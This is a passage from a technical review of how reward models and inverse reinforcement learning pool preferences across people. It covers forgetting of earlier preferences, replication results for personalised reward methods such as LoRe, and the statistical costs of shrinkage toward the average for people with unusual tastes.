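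BASIS's behaviour improved less than its reward predictions. After 10,000 demonstrations of fruit-picking, it still earned 15 less than the expert's return of 40. A version without any practice on earlier tasks matched or beat all three competitors in fruit-picking and on the motorway, so successor features alone account for part of BASIS's advantage there. That version did poorly at a simulated roundabout, the hardest of the three worlds.

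### What simulated demonstrators can show

A simulated demonstrator has a known reward, so researchers can calculate exactly how wrong an inferred reward is. They can also repeat an experiment with 20 different task orders, which would be impractical with a real robot owner. Backward transfer is much easier to measure in simulation because the true reward for an old task stays the same. If a robot in a real kitchen starts to displease its owner, later learning may have made its inferred reward for an old task less accurate, or the owner's preferences may have changed.

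Mendez and colleagues built the shared structure into the rewards, as Mangin and Oudeyer did in their experiment, so these simulations cannot show whether people's rewards share structure. The demonstrators in ELIRL's tests also followed optimal policies, whereas people make mistakes that may not fit any simple model of choice. They left human demonstrations to future work.

Researchers can, however, simulate a population that has nothing to share. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) includes this case in a study of students who use a tutoring system one after another. Each student asks 24 questions and then leaves. The system answers each question in two of six teaching styles, such as proofs or worked examples, and the student chooses between the two answers. Regret measures how much worse the displayed answers are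 than the best available one. Some regret is unavoidable because the system must always show two different answers, so the researchers subtract that amount.

Their method fits a mixture of Gaussians to the preferences of past students and uses it as the prior for the next student. Compared with learning each student's preferences from scratch, this lowered regret by 14 to 16 per cent for the first quarter of students to arrive and by 27 to 31 per cent for the last quarter. Forward transfer therefore grew with experience, as it did in ELIRL.

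Sharing did not always help. Two competing methods learned the average student's preferences but not how widely students varied. On eight new types of student, both did worse than learning each student's preferences from scratch. A prior that is too narrow shrinks estimates too strongly toward its mean. When Puech and colleagues replaced their population model with a single narrow type, regret rose by 9 to 30 per cent in the main tests.

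To limit such harm, the method uses the population prior only after it has improved predictions for earlier students. After each student leaves, the system compares how well two learners predicted that student's choices, one starting from the population prior and the other from scratch. The population learner takes control after at least eight students if its average advantage exceeds half a standard error. In the simulation without shared structure, a version without this check had 13 per cent more regret than learning from scratch, while the full method did about as well as learning from scratch.

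Language models simulated all the students in the tutoring tests. Two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons, and the simulated students agreed with them 73 and 74 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. This suggests that the simulated choices were plausible readings of the written student profiles, but real students may have preferences that a short profile leaves out.

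### How later tasks change earlier rewards

In ELIRL, every change to the shared reward components L also changes the rewards of earlier tasks, without any retraining. Later learning can therefore help a robot with its old chores, but it can't help a student who has already left.

The change can also harm old tasks, because their coefficients stay frozen. Suppose the two features are tidiness and quiet, the only component is (1, 0), and an old task has a coefficient of 2, so its reward is (2, 0). If later tasks enlarge the component to (2, 0), the old task's reward becomes (4, 0). When the penalty on L is weak, the sparsity penalty alone can cause this growth, because it makes each new coefficient slightly too small and the update of L compensates by enlarging the component.

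Refitting the old task's coefficient, s, fixes this. ELIRL has stored that task's single-task estimate, α = (2, 0). If we ignore the sparsity penalty, the new coefficient is the s that minimises (2 − 2s)², which is 1, and this restores the reward to (2, 0). Refitting takes one run of the lasso and adds about a hundredth of a second per task in Objectworld.

Doubling a whole reward does not change which action is best, and standardising the reward removes the doubling, so neither of ELIRL's two error measures would detect this failure. The doubling still matters if the robot predicts how consistently the owner will choose, because an advantage of 2 means odds of about 7 to 1, while an advantage of 4 means about 55 to 1. It also matters if the robot adds the reward to a separately stated goal, because the reward then gets twice the weight it should.

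A change in direction does more damage. Suppose the components are tidiness, (1, 0), and quiet, (0, 1), and the old task's coefficients are 2 and 0. If the components drift until they are the sum and the difference of tidiness and quiet, the frozen coefficients give a reward of 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2). The robot now values quiet as much as tidiness in a task where the owner never cared about noise. Re-fitting changes the coefficients to 1 and 1, which makes the reward (2, 0) again. Mixing components is harmless when a learner fits all the components and coefficients together, but it can cause errors when some coefficients are frozen.

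Re-fitting the coefficients can recover an earlier reward only to the extent that the new components can represent it. If the only component changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and both features affect behaviour equally, the best coefficient is 1 and the reward becomes (1, 1). This is closer to the original reward of (2, 0) than the (2, 2) that results from keeping the old coefficient, but the robot still prefers quiet, a preference the owner never showed.

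In tests by Mendez and colleagues, learning later tasks on the whole improved the rewards learned for earlier ones. The rewards that got worse were mainly those for the earliest tasks. Re-fitting reduced these losses and made the gains considerably larger.

It makes sense that the losses fall on the earliest tasks, because those tasks had no components from other tasks to draw on and their coefficients were set when each new task could still change L a great deal. By the hundredth task, one new task has little influence on L, and the components have little time left to move away from its coefficients.

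Re-fitting also helped when tasks had different features. Mendez and colleagues created 40 versions of Objectworld with grids of different sizes and either three or five outer colours, and gave the learner ten tasks in each. Sharing across versions made the rewards more accurate than sharing only within a version. Moving between versions changed the common components a lot, and re-fitting compensated for this.

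### Storing strategies instead of components

Another way to protect earlier learning is to store whole strategies and reuse them. Fast Lifelong Adaptive IRL (FLAIR) does this for people who perform the same task in different styles, adding a new strategy only when a mixture of old ones fails. A mixture is a weighted average of the actions that the strategies output. FLAIR tries many random sets of weights and keeps the set whose trajectory visits states most like those in the new demonstration.

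This search takes much less practice than learning a new policy. In three simulated control tasks with ten demonstrations each, Chen and colleagues found that FLAIR needed on average 78 per cent fewer practice episodes than two competing methods to model a demonstration equally well. The actual reduction may be larger, because the comparison left out seven of the competitors' policies that had not caught up after 10,000 episodes. FLAIR's policies also earned returns that were on average 57 per cent higher than those of the best competitor.

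Sharing reduces how much the robot needs to practice, but each person still provides a demonstration. Mixing strategies can also fail. If one swerves left around an obstacle and another swerves right, their average may go straight into it.

In the simulation with 100 demonstrations, the researchers made 95 of them by randomly mixing five basic policies, which suits a method based on mixtures. Five strategies would have been enough in principle, but FLAIR kept 17 for balancing a pendulum, 10 for landing a spacecraft and 6 for walking on two legs. Its task performance was as good as with ten demonstrations, or better.

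Chen and colleagues also tested FLAIR with people. One person taught a robot arm four table tennis strokes: push, slice, topspin and lob. Another 28 people then each demonstrated their favorite stroke five times. The robot performed the policies in random order, so the participants rated its attempts without knowing which method had produced them.

| Robot's policy | Rating for the task | Rating for matching the person's style |
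|---|---|---|
| Best mixture of the four strokes | 66.9 | 96.6 |
| New policy learned from scratch | 56.6 | 90.0 |
| Deliberately bad mixture | 59.5 | 70.3 |

The best mixture had a statistically significant advantage over both alternatives on both ratings. This is evidence of forward transfer from one real person to others, although their true rewards are unknown and they were all choosing among ways to hit a ball.

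FLAIR stores its mixing weights but keeps training the shared task reward and each strategy's policy, so it has the same weakness as ELIRL's frozen coefficients. Chen and colleagues warn that the learned rewards keep changing and could suffer catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys what a model learned before. They also warn that unrepresentative early demonstrators could bias the shared task reward and leave FLAIR with too little variety in the strategies it mixes. They suggest, among other things, letting new strategies model old demonstrations, which would serve the same purpose as re-fitting in ELIRL.

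### Harm to earlier preferences in language models

Many systems have no coefficients to re-fit, because one set of network parameters stores every preference. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, measured what happens when such a system learns one objective after another. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The trained model π still implies a reward for each answer,

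r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

up to a term that depends only on the prompt x, where π₀ is the original model and β is a fixed scale. The margin is the average amount by which this reward favours the answer that people chose over the one they rejected. Accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, so the original model scores 50 per cent. The table gives the results for the first objective, before and after training on the second.

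| First objective, then second | Margin before | Margin after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, then harmless (HH-RLHF data) | 0.73 | 0.23 | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| Harmless, then helpful (HH-RLHF data) | 0.93 | 0.71 | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| Verbosity, then coherence | 4.05 | 3.78 | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| Coherence, then verbosity | 0.93 | 0.72 | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| Helpful, then harmless (PKU-SafeRLHF data) | 0.62 | 1.23 | 67.3% | 57.4% |
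| Harmless, then helpful (PKU-SafeRLHF data) | 14.07 | 16.93 | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| Instruction-following, then honesty | 8.20 | 15.11 | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| Honesty, then instruction-following | 5.33 | 13.11 | 82.4% | 84.1% |

Backward transfer depended on how the objectives were related. Instruction-following and honesty improved each other, and training on either one alone raised accuracy on the other above 84 per cent. In the HH-RLHF data, training for helpfulness alone pushed harmlessness below the original model's level, and training for harmlessness alone did the same to helpfulness. Training order also mattered, since harmlessness training removed 69 per cent of the helpfulness margin, while helpfulness training removed only 24 per cent of the harmlessness margin.

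Averages can hide losses. In the PKU-SafeRLHF data, the average helpfulness margin doubled after harmlessness training while accuracy fell by ten points, so large improvements on some pairs outweighed losses on many others. In the HH-RLHF data, the helpfulness comparisons on which the model had been most confident lost the most. Similarly, a robot's average performance on its old chores could improve while its performance on one of them got much worse.

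Bhandari and colleagues found that the second objective pushed the parameters almost at right angles to the first in all eight cases. A single step at right angles leaves the first objective unchanged to a first approximation, but each stage in the HH-RLHF experiments took about 281 steps, and small effects can add up. Bhandari and colleagues regard gradual drift or unequal signal strength as likelier causes of harm than direct opposition between the objectives, though they measured only the small set of parameters they trained.

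Orthogonal gradient descent is a common way to preserve what a model learned first. It removes from each update the part that points along gradients from earlier data. *HPSv3++* (2026) uses it to preserve a reward model's earlier preferences about images while extending the model to the output of newer image generators. However, updates that are already nearly orthogonal on average can evidently still do harm, which complicates this remedy, although it may protect particular examples that the average obscures.

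Compatible preferences may need no such protection. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), one language model learned three complementary user preferences in sequence, from 500 interactions each, and kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones. This result covers only preferences that a single answer can satisfy at once. If two housemates wanted opposite things from the radio, one model without personal weights would have to give up one preference to learn the other.

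Recommendation is a harder case because both the items and people's interests change. *KuaiRecV2* (2026) trains a recommender on seven days of data, one day at a time, and retests it after each day on choices from the first. Two standard protections did not prevent substantial forgetting. One mixed 5 per cent of the old examples into later training, and the other penalised changes to parameters that had mattered earlier. But worse predictions of first-day choices are not always a fault, because a recommender should retain lasting tastes but may be right to drop passing interests. A test on old choices alone cannot show which of these was lost.

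### New weights on fixed components

When people's values change, a learner needs to replace old preferences instead of preserving them. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a way to do this without retraining the whole system. The method learns a set of basis rewards from many people, much as LoRe does, but allows negative weights. A "jury" of personal reward models then ranks several answers from a language model, and a voting rule picks the winner.

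To keep up with changing values, the system recruits new people at intervals and asks them some of the original questions. As in LoRe, it fits only the newcomers' weights and leaves the basis rewards frozen. It never refits the weights of current jurors, who leave after a fixed number of rounds. A juror who changes their mind still votes with their old weights until their term ends, so the system relies on newcomers to represent the change.

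Freedman proves a bound on the distance between the jury and the current population. Only rankings count in the vote, so the theorem describes each person by the direction of their weight vector and ignores its length. If the population moves by at most δ per round and jurors stay for ω rounds, then

distance ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2.

The estimation error comes from fitting each juror's weights to a few comparisons, and the sampling error from having a limited number of jurors. The last term is the error from keeping old jurors, who joined (ω − 1)/2 rounds ago on average. With δ = 0.02, having jurors serve for 11 rounds adds up to 0.1 to the error. Having them serve for one round adds nothing but leaves far fewer jurors. Recruiting more people reduces the sampling error only slowly when there are many components. With six components, the guaranteed reduction from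 doubling the jury is at most about 13 per cent.

In a demonstration with simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, the fitted rewards ranked pairs of answers the same way as the true rewards 86 to 91 per cent of the time. Freedman wrote the typical values of each century by hand and supplied the six components, which represented moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. The test therefore measures how well the system fits weights, but not whether components learned in one period would suit another.

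The bound has the same gap, because it compares people only after replacing each person's reward with the closest one that the frozen components can express. If owners begin to care about saving electricity and no component represents it, the distance in the theorem could stay small even though the system fails to account for the change. Adding electricity to the existing components would solve this, but it would also change the rewards of earlier people, so the system would have to re-fit their weights.

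## Whether components learned from some people fit others

Freezing components saves a system from re-fitting everyone it has already served, but only if the components also suit people who arrive later. Most of the evidence on this comes from people choosing between two answers from a language model, which is simpler behaviour than a demonstration. A demonstrator acts in an environment, so the learner has to model their planning and gets no data on situations they never reach. Someone comparing two answers can see both outcomes, and the system decides which pairs to show. Potential shaping is also no longer a problem, because the only ambiguity that unlimited choices would leave is a bonus shared by every answer to the same prompt, which affects no choice. But a single choice provides at most one bit of information, while a demonstration may contain dozens of decisions.

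With demonstrations, researchers can test how well an agent acts on the learned reward in a new environment. In tests with choices, the model learns the shared components from other people, then fits a newcomer's personal weights to a few of the newcomer's choices. Researchers usually report accuracy, the share of the newcomer's remaining choices that the learned reward predicts, which would be 50 per cent by guessing.

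### More people or more choices from each

In full, the bound of Barreto and colleagues on the gap between training loss and population loss, for m raters who each make n comparisons and a loss between 0 and 1, is

[ g + √( g² + 18gm(W/n + B) ) ] / 3m, with g = ln(2/δ),

where W again measures variation within one person's choices, B measures variation between people and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Suppose W is 0.04, B is 0.01 and δ is 0.05.

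| Raters | Comparisons from each | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |

Collecting unlimited comparisons from 100 raters barely improves the bound, because those 100 people may not be typical of the population, however accurately the learner estimates their preferences. Spreading the original 1,000 comparisons over 1,000 people more than halves the bound.

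This version applies to one model fixed in advance. For a model chosen because it fits the data, g becomes ln(2C/δ), where C is the number of noticeably different models the learner could have chosen. Letting a model distinguish between people makes C much larger, but g grows only with the logarithm of C, so a millionfold increase in C raises g by about 14.

The bound also applies to people who were not in the training data, provided that fitting their weights counts as part of the model. Each time the model is applied to a person, during training or afterwards, it must fit the weights to a fresh sample of their choices and predict the rest. Ordinary joint training fits the features and the weights to the same choices, so the guarantee for new people does not apply to it directly.

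### Simulated newcomers

To control how much people disagree, Barreto and colleagues simulated raters who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs, which gives 8,192 possible raters. Each rater always chose the answer with the higher total score across these properties. The reward-feature model had to learn its own features from these choices, and the researchers tested it on 500 raters not used in training.

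Accuracy rose with the number of training raters. With enough raters and at least 32 learned features, accuracy hardly depended on how much the raters disagreed. A single reward for everyone became less accurate as disagreement grew, which is unavoidable when opposite tastes are equally common.

Given ten choices from a newcomer, the reward-feature model predicted about 70 per cent of their other choices. Thirty choices were enough for good results, and more helped only slightly. Neural networks with non-linear personalisation did poorly with ten choices, probably because they had too many parameters to fit. Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance with the same ten choices in their prompts.

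The simulation suits the reward-feature model because the raters' preferences were weighted sums of features and the raters made no mistakes. It may also have put the language models at a disadvantage, since what they have learned about human tastes helps little in predicting the choices of a rater who likes adverbs.

Barreto and colleagues therefore ran a second test with existing reward models in place of people, eight on one dataset and ten on another. They treated each in turn as the newcomer and gave the learner 50 of its choices. In most cases the reward-feature model matched or clearly beat a single reward. The test kept only pairs on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority, so the result applies to contested pairs. Each reward model also reflects the average taste of the many people whose choices trained it, and Barreto and colleagues expected a larger advantage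 with real individuals.

### LoRe and the attempts to repeat its results

Bose and colleagues tested their model, LoRe, on real individuals. In each of three datasets, they learned the basis rewards from half of the users and fitted only the weights for the other half.

In PersonalLLM, each simulated user is a mixture of ten reward models. Bose and colleagues created 1,000 training users and 1,000 newcomers, who each made nine choices. When users were very diverse, each closely following one of the ten reward models, LoRe predicted 93.3 per cent of newcomers' choices and a single reward predicted 86.4 per cent. The single reward did well partly because each pair contrasted a user's highest-scored and lowest-scored answers, and different reward models often agree on such pairs.

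The Reddit TLDR data contain real choices between summaries of Reddit posts. With 20 training raters and 50 choices from each of 20 newcomers, LoRe scored 66.2 per cent, against 60.0 for a single reward. The gain was larger on PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries compared answers during live conversations with language models. Newcomers supplied only about four examples each, yet LoRe scored 71.0 per cent against 61.0.

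*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) later reran LoRe as a baseline for their own methods. The table lists LoRe's accuracy on newcomers first and a single reward's second.

| Data | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
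|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse | 93.3 / 86.4 | not tested | 88.6 / 90.5 |
| TLDR, 100 choices per training rater | 66.2 / 60.0 | 68.6 / 67.8 | 61.0 / 59.0 |
| TLDR, 150 choices per training rater | 66.7 / 64.3 | 68.8 / 68.2 | 61.0 / 60.4 |
| PRISM | 71.0 / 61.0 | 63.1 / 64.2 | 59.7 / 60.2 |

On PRISM, the advantage disappeared in both re-runs. In November 2026, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues reported a bug in LoRe's released code that probably explains this, in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could therefore recognise the rejected answer by its punctuation, in both the training and test data. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers in the same way, accuracy fell from about 98 per cent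 to about 59, no better than the underlying pretrained reward model. Bose and colleagues confirmed to them that the bug had affected the published figures. It is unclear how much, since the published accuracy of 71 per cent is far below 98, but nobody has reproduced the ten-point gain.

A single reward can also do better on PRISM than the original comparison suggested. *PEBS* (2026), which calibrates reward models to individual raters, starts from one pooled model trained on 1,113 participants. Without adaptation, that model predicted 64.0 per cent of the choices of 278 other participants.

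At least part of the disagreement over PersonalLLM has a different explanation. Bose and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of frozen embeddings (the numbers a language model computes from a text), while Lee and colleagues retrained a whole small language model. As a result, Lee and colleagues' single reward was four points more accurate, which left less for personal weights to improve. This does not explain why LoRe itself scored nearly five points lower.

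On the TLDR summaries, LoRe stayed ahead in both re-runs, but by 0.6 to 2.0 points instead of 2.4 to 6.2. Each new person here supplied 50 choices, over ten times as many as in PRISM.

### Personal weights or a better common reward

A factored model can beat an ordinary single reward without learning anything about individuals, because its training may find a better common reward. To separate this effect from personalization, Eldagla and colleagues write each person's weights as w̄ + δ, where everyone shares w̄ and δ is that person's difference from it. Setting every δ to zero leaves a single reward built from the same components. Unlike LoRe, their model allows negative weights.

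On Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries, the model predicted new choices about three percentage points better than the pretrained reward model. The test used 200 people with a median of 225 pairs each. Removing all the personal remainders changed the model's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. LoRe fitted 99.5 per cent of its training choices but predicted only 61 per cent of new ones, so it had mostly memorised the training data.

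Eldagla and colleagues fitted the components and w̄ to 140 people, froze them, and then fitted only δ for each of 60 newcomers. The pretrained reward model scored 63.8 per cent on the newcomers.

| Choices from each newcomer | Common weights only | With a personal remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The components the model learned from some people also fit others, but only the common reward was useful. The part specific to each person mostly fit noise with five choices, and did not improve the results even with 50.

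A method that cannot detect personal preferences would also show no benefit from personal weights, so Eldagla and colleagues tested the method on preferences they had planted. They used PRISM's real embeddings but gave two groups of people opposite preferences along one direction. With 15 pairs per person, accuracy on new choices rose from 54 to 83 per cent. In a separate population of simulated people with varied tastes, personal weights predicted 91 per cent of choices, compared with 52 per cent for a single reward. If people's real preferences are as strong and simple as the planted ones, a shortage of data therefore cannot explain the lack of benefit. The method could have missed weaker preferences, or preferences that the frozen embeddings do not represent. Even among the simulated people, it matched only about half to their own planted preferences.

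The finding poses a problem for systems that depend on fitting new people to a fixed basis, such as Freedman's jury. If modeling how each person departs from the common opinion adds nothing, a jury of fitted models will mostly reproduce that opinion.

### Better ways to fit a newcomer

LoRe estimates each newcomer's weights from scratch, which risks overfitting when the newcomer has made only a few choices. Cai and colleagues instead learn starting weights from which a small adjustment works well. For each person in training, they take one gradient step from the shared starting weights, using a tenth of that person's choices. They then update both the starting weights and the basis rewards to reduce the loss on the other nine-tenths. Training thus imitates the arrival of a newcomer, as the bound for newcomers requires. Because a single step cannot move the weights far, the method also acts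 similarly to shrinkage. People with high losses count for more in the updates, which gives unusual users more influence.

With the original embeddings, this method reached 64.9 per cent accuracy for newcomers in PRISM, compared with 64.2 per cent for a single reward. Newer embeddings raised its accuracy to 65.2 per cent. On the TLDR summaries, it reached 69.0 per cent with 100 choices per training rater, compared with 67.8 per cent for a single reward. When Cai and colleagues removed the learned starting point, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1 per cent, the same as LoRe's.

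The paper also reports accuracy for the tenth of newcomers whom each model predicted worst, which was 37.9 per cent with the full method and 36.1 per cent without the learned starting point. Chance alone can produce figures below 50 per cent, so they don't necessarily mean that the models got these people's tastes backwards. If a model's true accuracy were 65 per cent for everyone and each person made twelve test choices, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 40 per cent.

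Lee and colleagues build uncertainty into their model. Their encoder estimates a newcomer's taste from each choice, along with a variance, and combines the estimates by relying more on the precise ones. The combined estimate determines the weights on the basis rewards. If those rewards disagree about a pair of answers, the model predicts less confidently. It scored 61.6 per cent on PRISM newcomers against 60.2 for a single reward, and 95.1 against 90.5 on very diverse PersonalLLM users. Its predicted probabilities were also more reliable, with the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies on PRISM falling from 0.084 to 0.027.

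Both methods gain about a point on PRISM, where Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal weights. These results are compatible, because the gain could come from better basis rewards or better starting weights, which help everyone. Lee and colleagues also retrained the language model, while Eldagla and colleagues kept theirs frozen. Comparing the adapted weights with the unadapted starting weights would show how much of the gain comes from personalization.

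Gains are much larger when the components are reused for a single, well-defined new preference. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained 20 reward components, called experts, and a router that weights them according to the prompt. Conventional training produced experts that behaved almost alike, so they added penalties that make the router use few experts at a time while spreading use across all of them, and that reduce the correlation between the experts' scores. They then froze the experts and adapted the router with 50 examples.

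Accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1 per cent, compared with a gain of 9.6 points for conventional experts. But the targets were seven attributes, such as humour and scientific rigour, rather than people. The unadapted model often ranked responses in the opposite order to the one the attribute required, which left a lot of room for improvement. Accuracy rose from about 30 to 81 per cent on humour, but by less than five points on factual accuracy, which ordinary reward models already reward.

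The same method gained only 2.5 points on PersonalLLM's simulated users, who mix several tastes. Two kinds of conventional expert became slightly less accurate after adaptation. Distinct components therefore seem easier to recombine than overlapping ones. However, the large gain on attributes is a poor predictor of the gain for a typical person.

### Describing the newcomer in words

A language model can also use information about a person to predict which answer they would prefer, without fitting any weights. Newer models do better than the chance-level results from 2024, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), GPT-5.2 received a user's query, stored memories about that user and two answers. It predicted the user's choice 58.1 per cent of the time, even though users had expressed strong preferences in these comparisons. Giving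 it explicit criteria raised this to 59.6 per cent. A pretrained reward model given the same memories scored 52.9 per cent.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) compared automated judges' scores with human ratings of personalised answers. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and small reward models trained to score such answers all had rank correlations of only about 0.3 with the human ratings. Trained human annotators agreed only moderately with one another, so inconsistent ratings may explain part of the low correlation. Stronger language models have appeared since both tests.

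Some methods first turn a user's past choices into a description. SynthesizeMe writes a persona from those choices and uses it to prompt a judge. In tests by Cai and colleagues, it scored 63.4 per cent on PRISM newcomers, slightly below the 64.2 per cent scored by a single reward, and fine-tuning raised it to 64.5 per cent. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to infer a persona suited to the current question and then write a weighted scoring guide. To reduce noise, the method averages several guides with scores based on the preferences of similar users, which is another form of partial pooling. The method improved on earlier results by 2.31 per cent on average, and the averaging added about 3 per cent more.

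*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge can recognise what a particular person needs. It uses 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of points that the user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that covered those points and another that avoided them. Human annotators scored how well the answers met the user's needs, giving the first set an average of about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

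The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer in 72 to 76 per cent of cases, depending on the subject area. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67 to 74 per cent and GPT-5.1 scored 65 to 71. The judges were given no information about the user in these main tests. They must have relied on what most people want, or on small differences in general quality, since annotators also rated the rejected answers somewhat less helpful. Adding the user's raw history made judges less accurate. When a separate model first used the history to predict what the user wanted, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original level.

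Models trained for personalisation did no better than the leading general judges. Most scored between 58 and 68 per cent, and one was close to chance. The benchmark has only one question per user, so it cannot test whether a model learns someone's weights from several choices. Its scores are therefore not comparable with those on PRISM, where each person answers repeatedly.

### What accuracy can establish about a person

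High accuracy on new choices shows that a learned reward ranks answers much as the person does, for pairs like those in the test. It does not measure how strong the person's preferences are, because accuracy depends only on the ranking. Even a correct reward can have low accuracy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person chooses the better of two answers only 65 per cent of the time when the answers' rewards differ by 0.6, so even the person's true reward could not predict more of those choices.

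Researchers also know little about each individual, which the published averages don't show. In the PRISM data that Eldagla and colleagues used, the median person had 15 test choices. If a model predicts ten of them correctly, the 95 per cent interval for its true accuracy on that person runs from 42 to 85 per cent. Data from many people can show that personal weights help on average, but not whose weights are right.

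Rewards with the same accuracy can also have very different weights. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 people into two halves and fitted a common reward to each. Both rewards predicted the second half's choices with about 67 per cent accuracy, and their scores had a correlation of 0.92. But the cosine between the two weight vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.37. The vectors differed mostly in directions along which the test answers hardly varied, so the differences could matter on other kinds of answers. A common reward fitted to PRISM scored 59.8 per cent on Community Alignment, below the pretrained model's 63.6 per cent.

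A system that uses a reward to choose or train answers can run into such cases because it looks for extreme scores. Barreto and colleagues had their adapted model pick the best of up to 40 answers written by other language models. The simulated newcomers preferred its picks to those of a single reward, and the advantage grew with the number of answers available. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by accuracy on their benchmark and by the quality of the answers each selected from 16 candidates. The two rankings correlated only weakly, at 0.26, or 0.37 when the reward models were used to train a language model instead. Both correlations were higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, but with only six models, correlations of this size often arise by chance.

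## Whether pooling hides what an individual wants

A reward model can predict most people's choices well and still be wrong about someone with rare tastes. Sceptics argue that pooling makes such errors more likely, because other people's data help least with someone who is unlike everyone else. Pooling lowers the average error because most people are fairly typical, but it raises the error for the unusual few.

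The Gaussian model of shrinkage supports this argument. Take the earlier case with a population mean of 0, a between-person variance of 1, and four demonstrations with a noise variance of 4. Partial pooling halves the average squared error, from 1 to 0.5. But for someone whose true weight is 3, it raises the expected error from 1 to 2.5. In general, pooling makes the estimate worse for anyone whose true weight is further from the mean than

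√(2τ² + σ²/n),

where τ² is the variance between people, σ² the noise variance and n the number of demonstrations. Here that distance is 1.73, and about 8 per cent of people are beyond it. With more data the share rises towards 16 per cent, although the harm to each of them becomes tiny.

Many people are also unusual in some respect. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which 60 per cent of annotators prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer nuanced caveats, and notes that one user can be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once. If three such preferences were independent and each split 60 to 40, only about 22 per cent of people would be in the majority on all three. About 6 per cent would be in the minority on all three, and a model that followed the majority would get all three preferences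 wrong for them.

Pooling can produce a wrong estimate of what a person wants because it shrinks their estimate too much, because the shared basis lacks something they care about, or because the model restricts how the components can be combined for them. Only the error from shrinkage disappears as the person provides more data.

### Shrinkage towards the average

Suppose that owners' average weight on having the radio on is +1, with a between-person variance of 0.25, and that each demonstration has a noise variance of 4. Under this model only about 2 per cent of people dislike the radio. A new owner's demonstrations average −2. Vasishth (2018), in *Hierarchical Linear Models*, describes the estimate as a compromise between the prior mean and the sample mean, each weighted by its precision, which is one divided by the variance. The population has a precision of 4, and four demonstrations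 have a precision of 1, so the estimate is

(4 × 1 + 1 × (−2)) / (4 + 1) = +0.4.

The robot therefore turns the radio on, although the owner's demonstrations suggest that the owner dislikes it. Under this model, this is a reasonable choice, because an owner with these demonstrations has only about a 19 per cent chance of disliking the radio. But if this owner does dislike it, the estimate has the wrong sign. If the owner's average stays at −2, the estimate changes as follows.

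| Demonstrations | Estimated weight on the radio |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.82 |
| 4 | +0.40 |
| 8 | 0 |
| 16 | −0.50 |
| 64 | −1.40 |

The estimate turns negative only after more than eight demonstrations, by which time the owner may have given up on the robot.

Shrinkage is useful when extreme estimates are mostly noise. Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014), in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, could check whether extreme estimates were mostly noise because 64 people made 138 choices between monetary lotteries in each of two sessions a week apart. Scheibehenne and Pachur fitted two models of risky choice, once separately for each person and once hierarchically. In the separate fits, people with extreme values in one session tended to have them in the other, so shrinkage removed some stable individual differences.

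The effect was largest for a parameter that measures how consistently someone chooses the lottery they value more, similar to the inverse temperature in Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's model. In one model, the parameter's correlation between sessions was 0.74 with separate fits and 0.29 with hierarchical fits. A few people with very high values in both sessions accounted for part of the 0.74. Even so, the hierarchical fits had a lower average squared error, by factors of 1.16 and 1.1 in the two models. This matches the pattern sceptics describe, in which pooling reduces the average error but loses information about unusual people.

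Scheibehenne and Pachur attribute much of the shrinkage to an ambiguity in the models. Greater sensitivity to money and greater consistency have similar effects on choices, so a person's choices provide little evidence about either one alone, and the estimates are pulled toward the population mean. When they fixed the consistency parameter, the estimates of sensitivity shrank far less. IRL has a similar ambiguity between the size of a reward and the consistency of the demonstrator, so pooling could hide real differences between people in the same way.

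Hierarchical fits can also raise the correlation between sessions without necessarily measuring individuals better. Katahira, Oba and Toyama (2024), in *Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?*, simulated a population whose true values had a standard deviation of 1. Half the people gave precise data, with a standard error of 0.5, and half gave imprecise data, with a standard error of 2. Learning a population prior raised the correlation between sessions from 0.413 to 0.657. Such a prior keeps about 80 per cent of a precisely measured person's distance from the mean, but only about 20 per cent of an imprecisely measured person's, so the second group has little influence on the correlation. If everyone's data were equally precise, the prior would not change the correlation.

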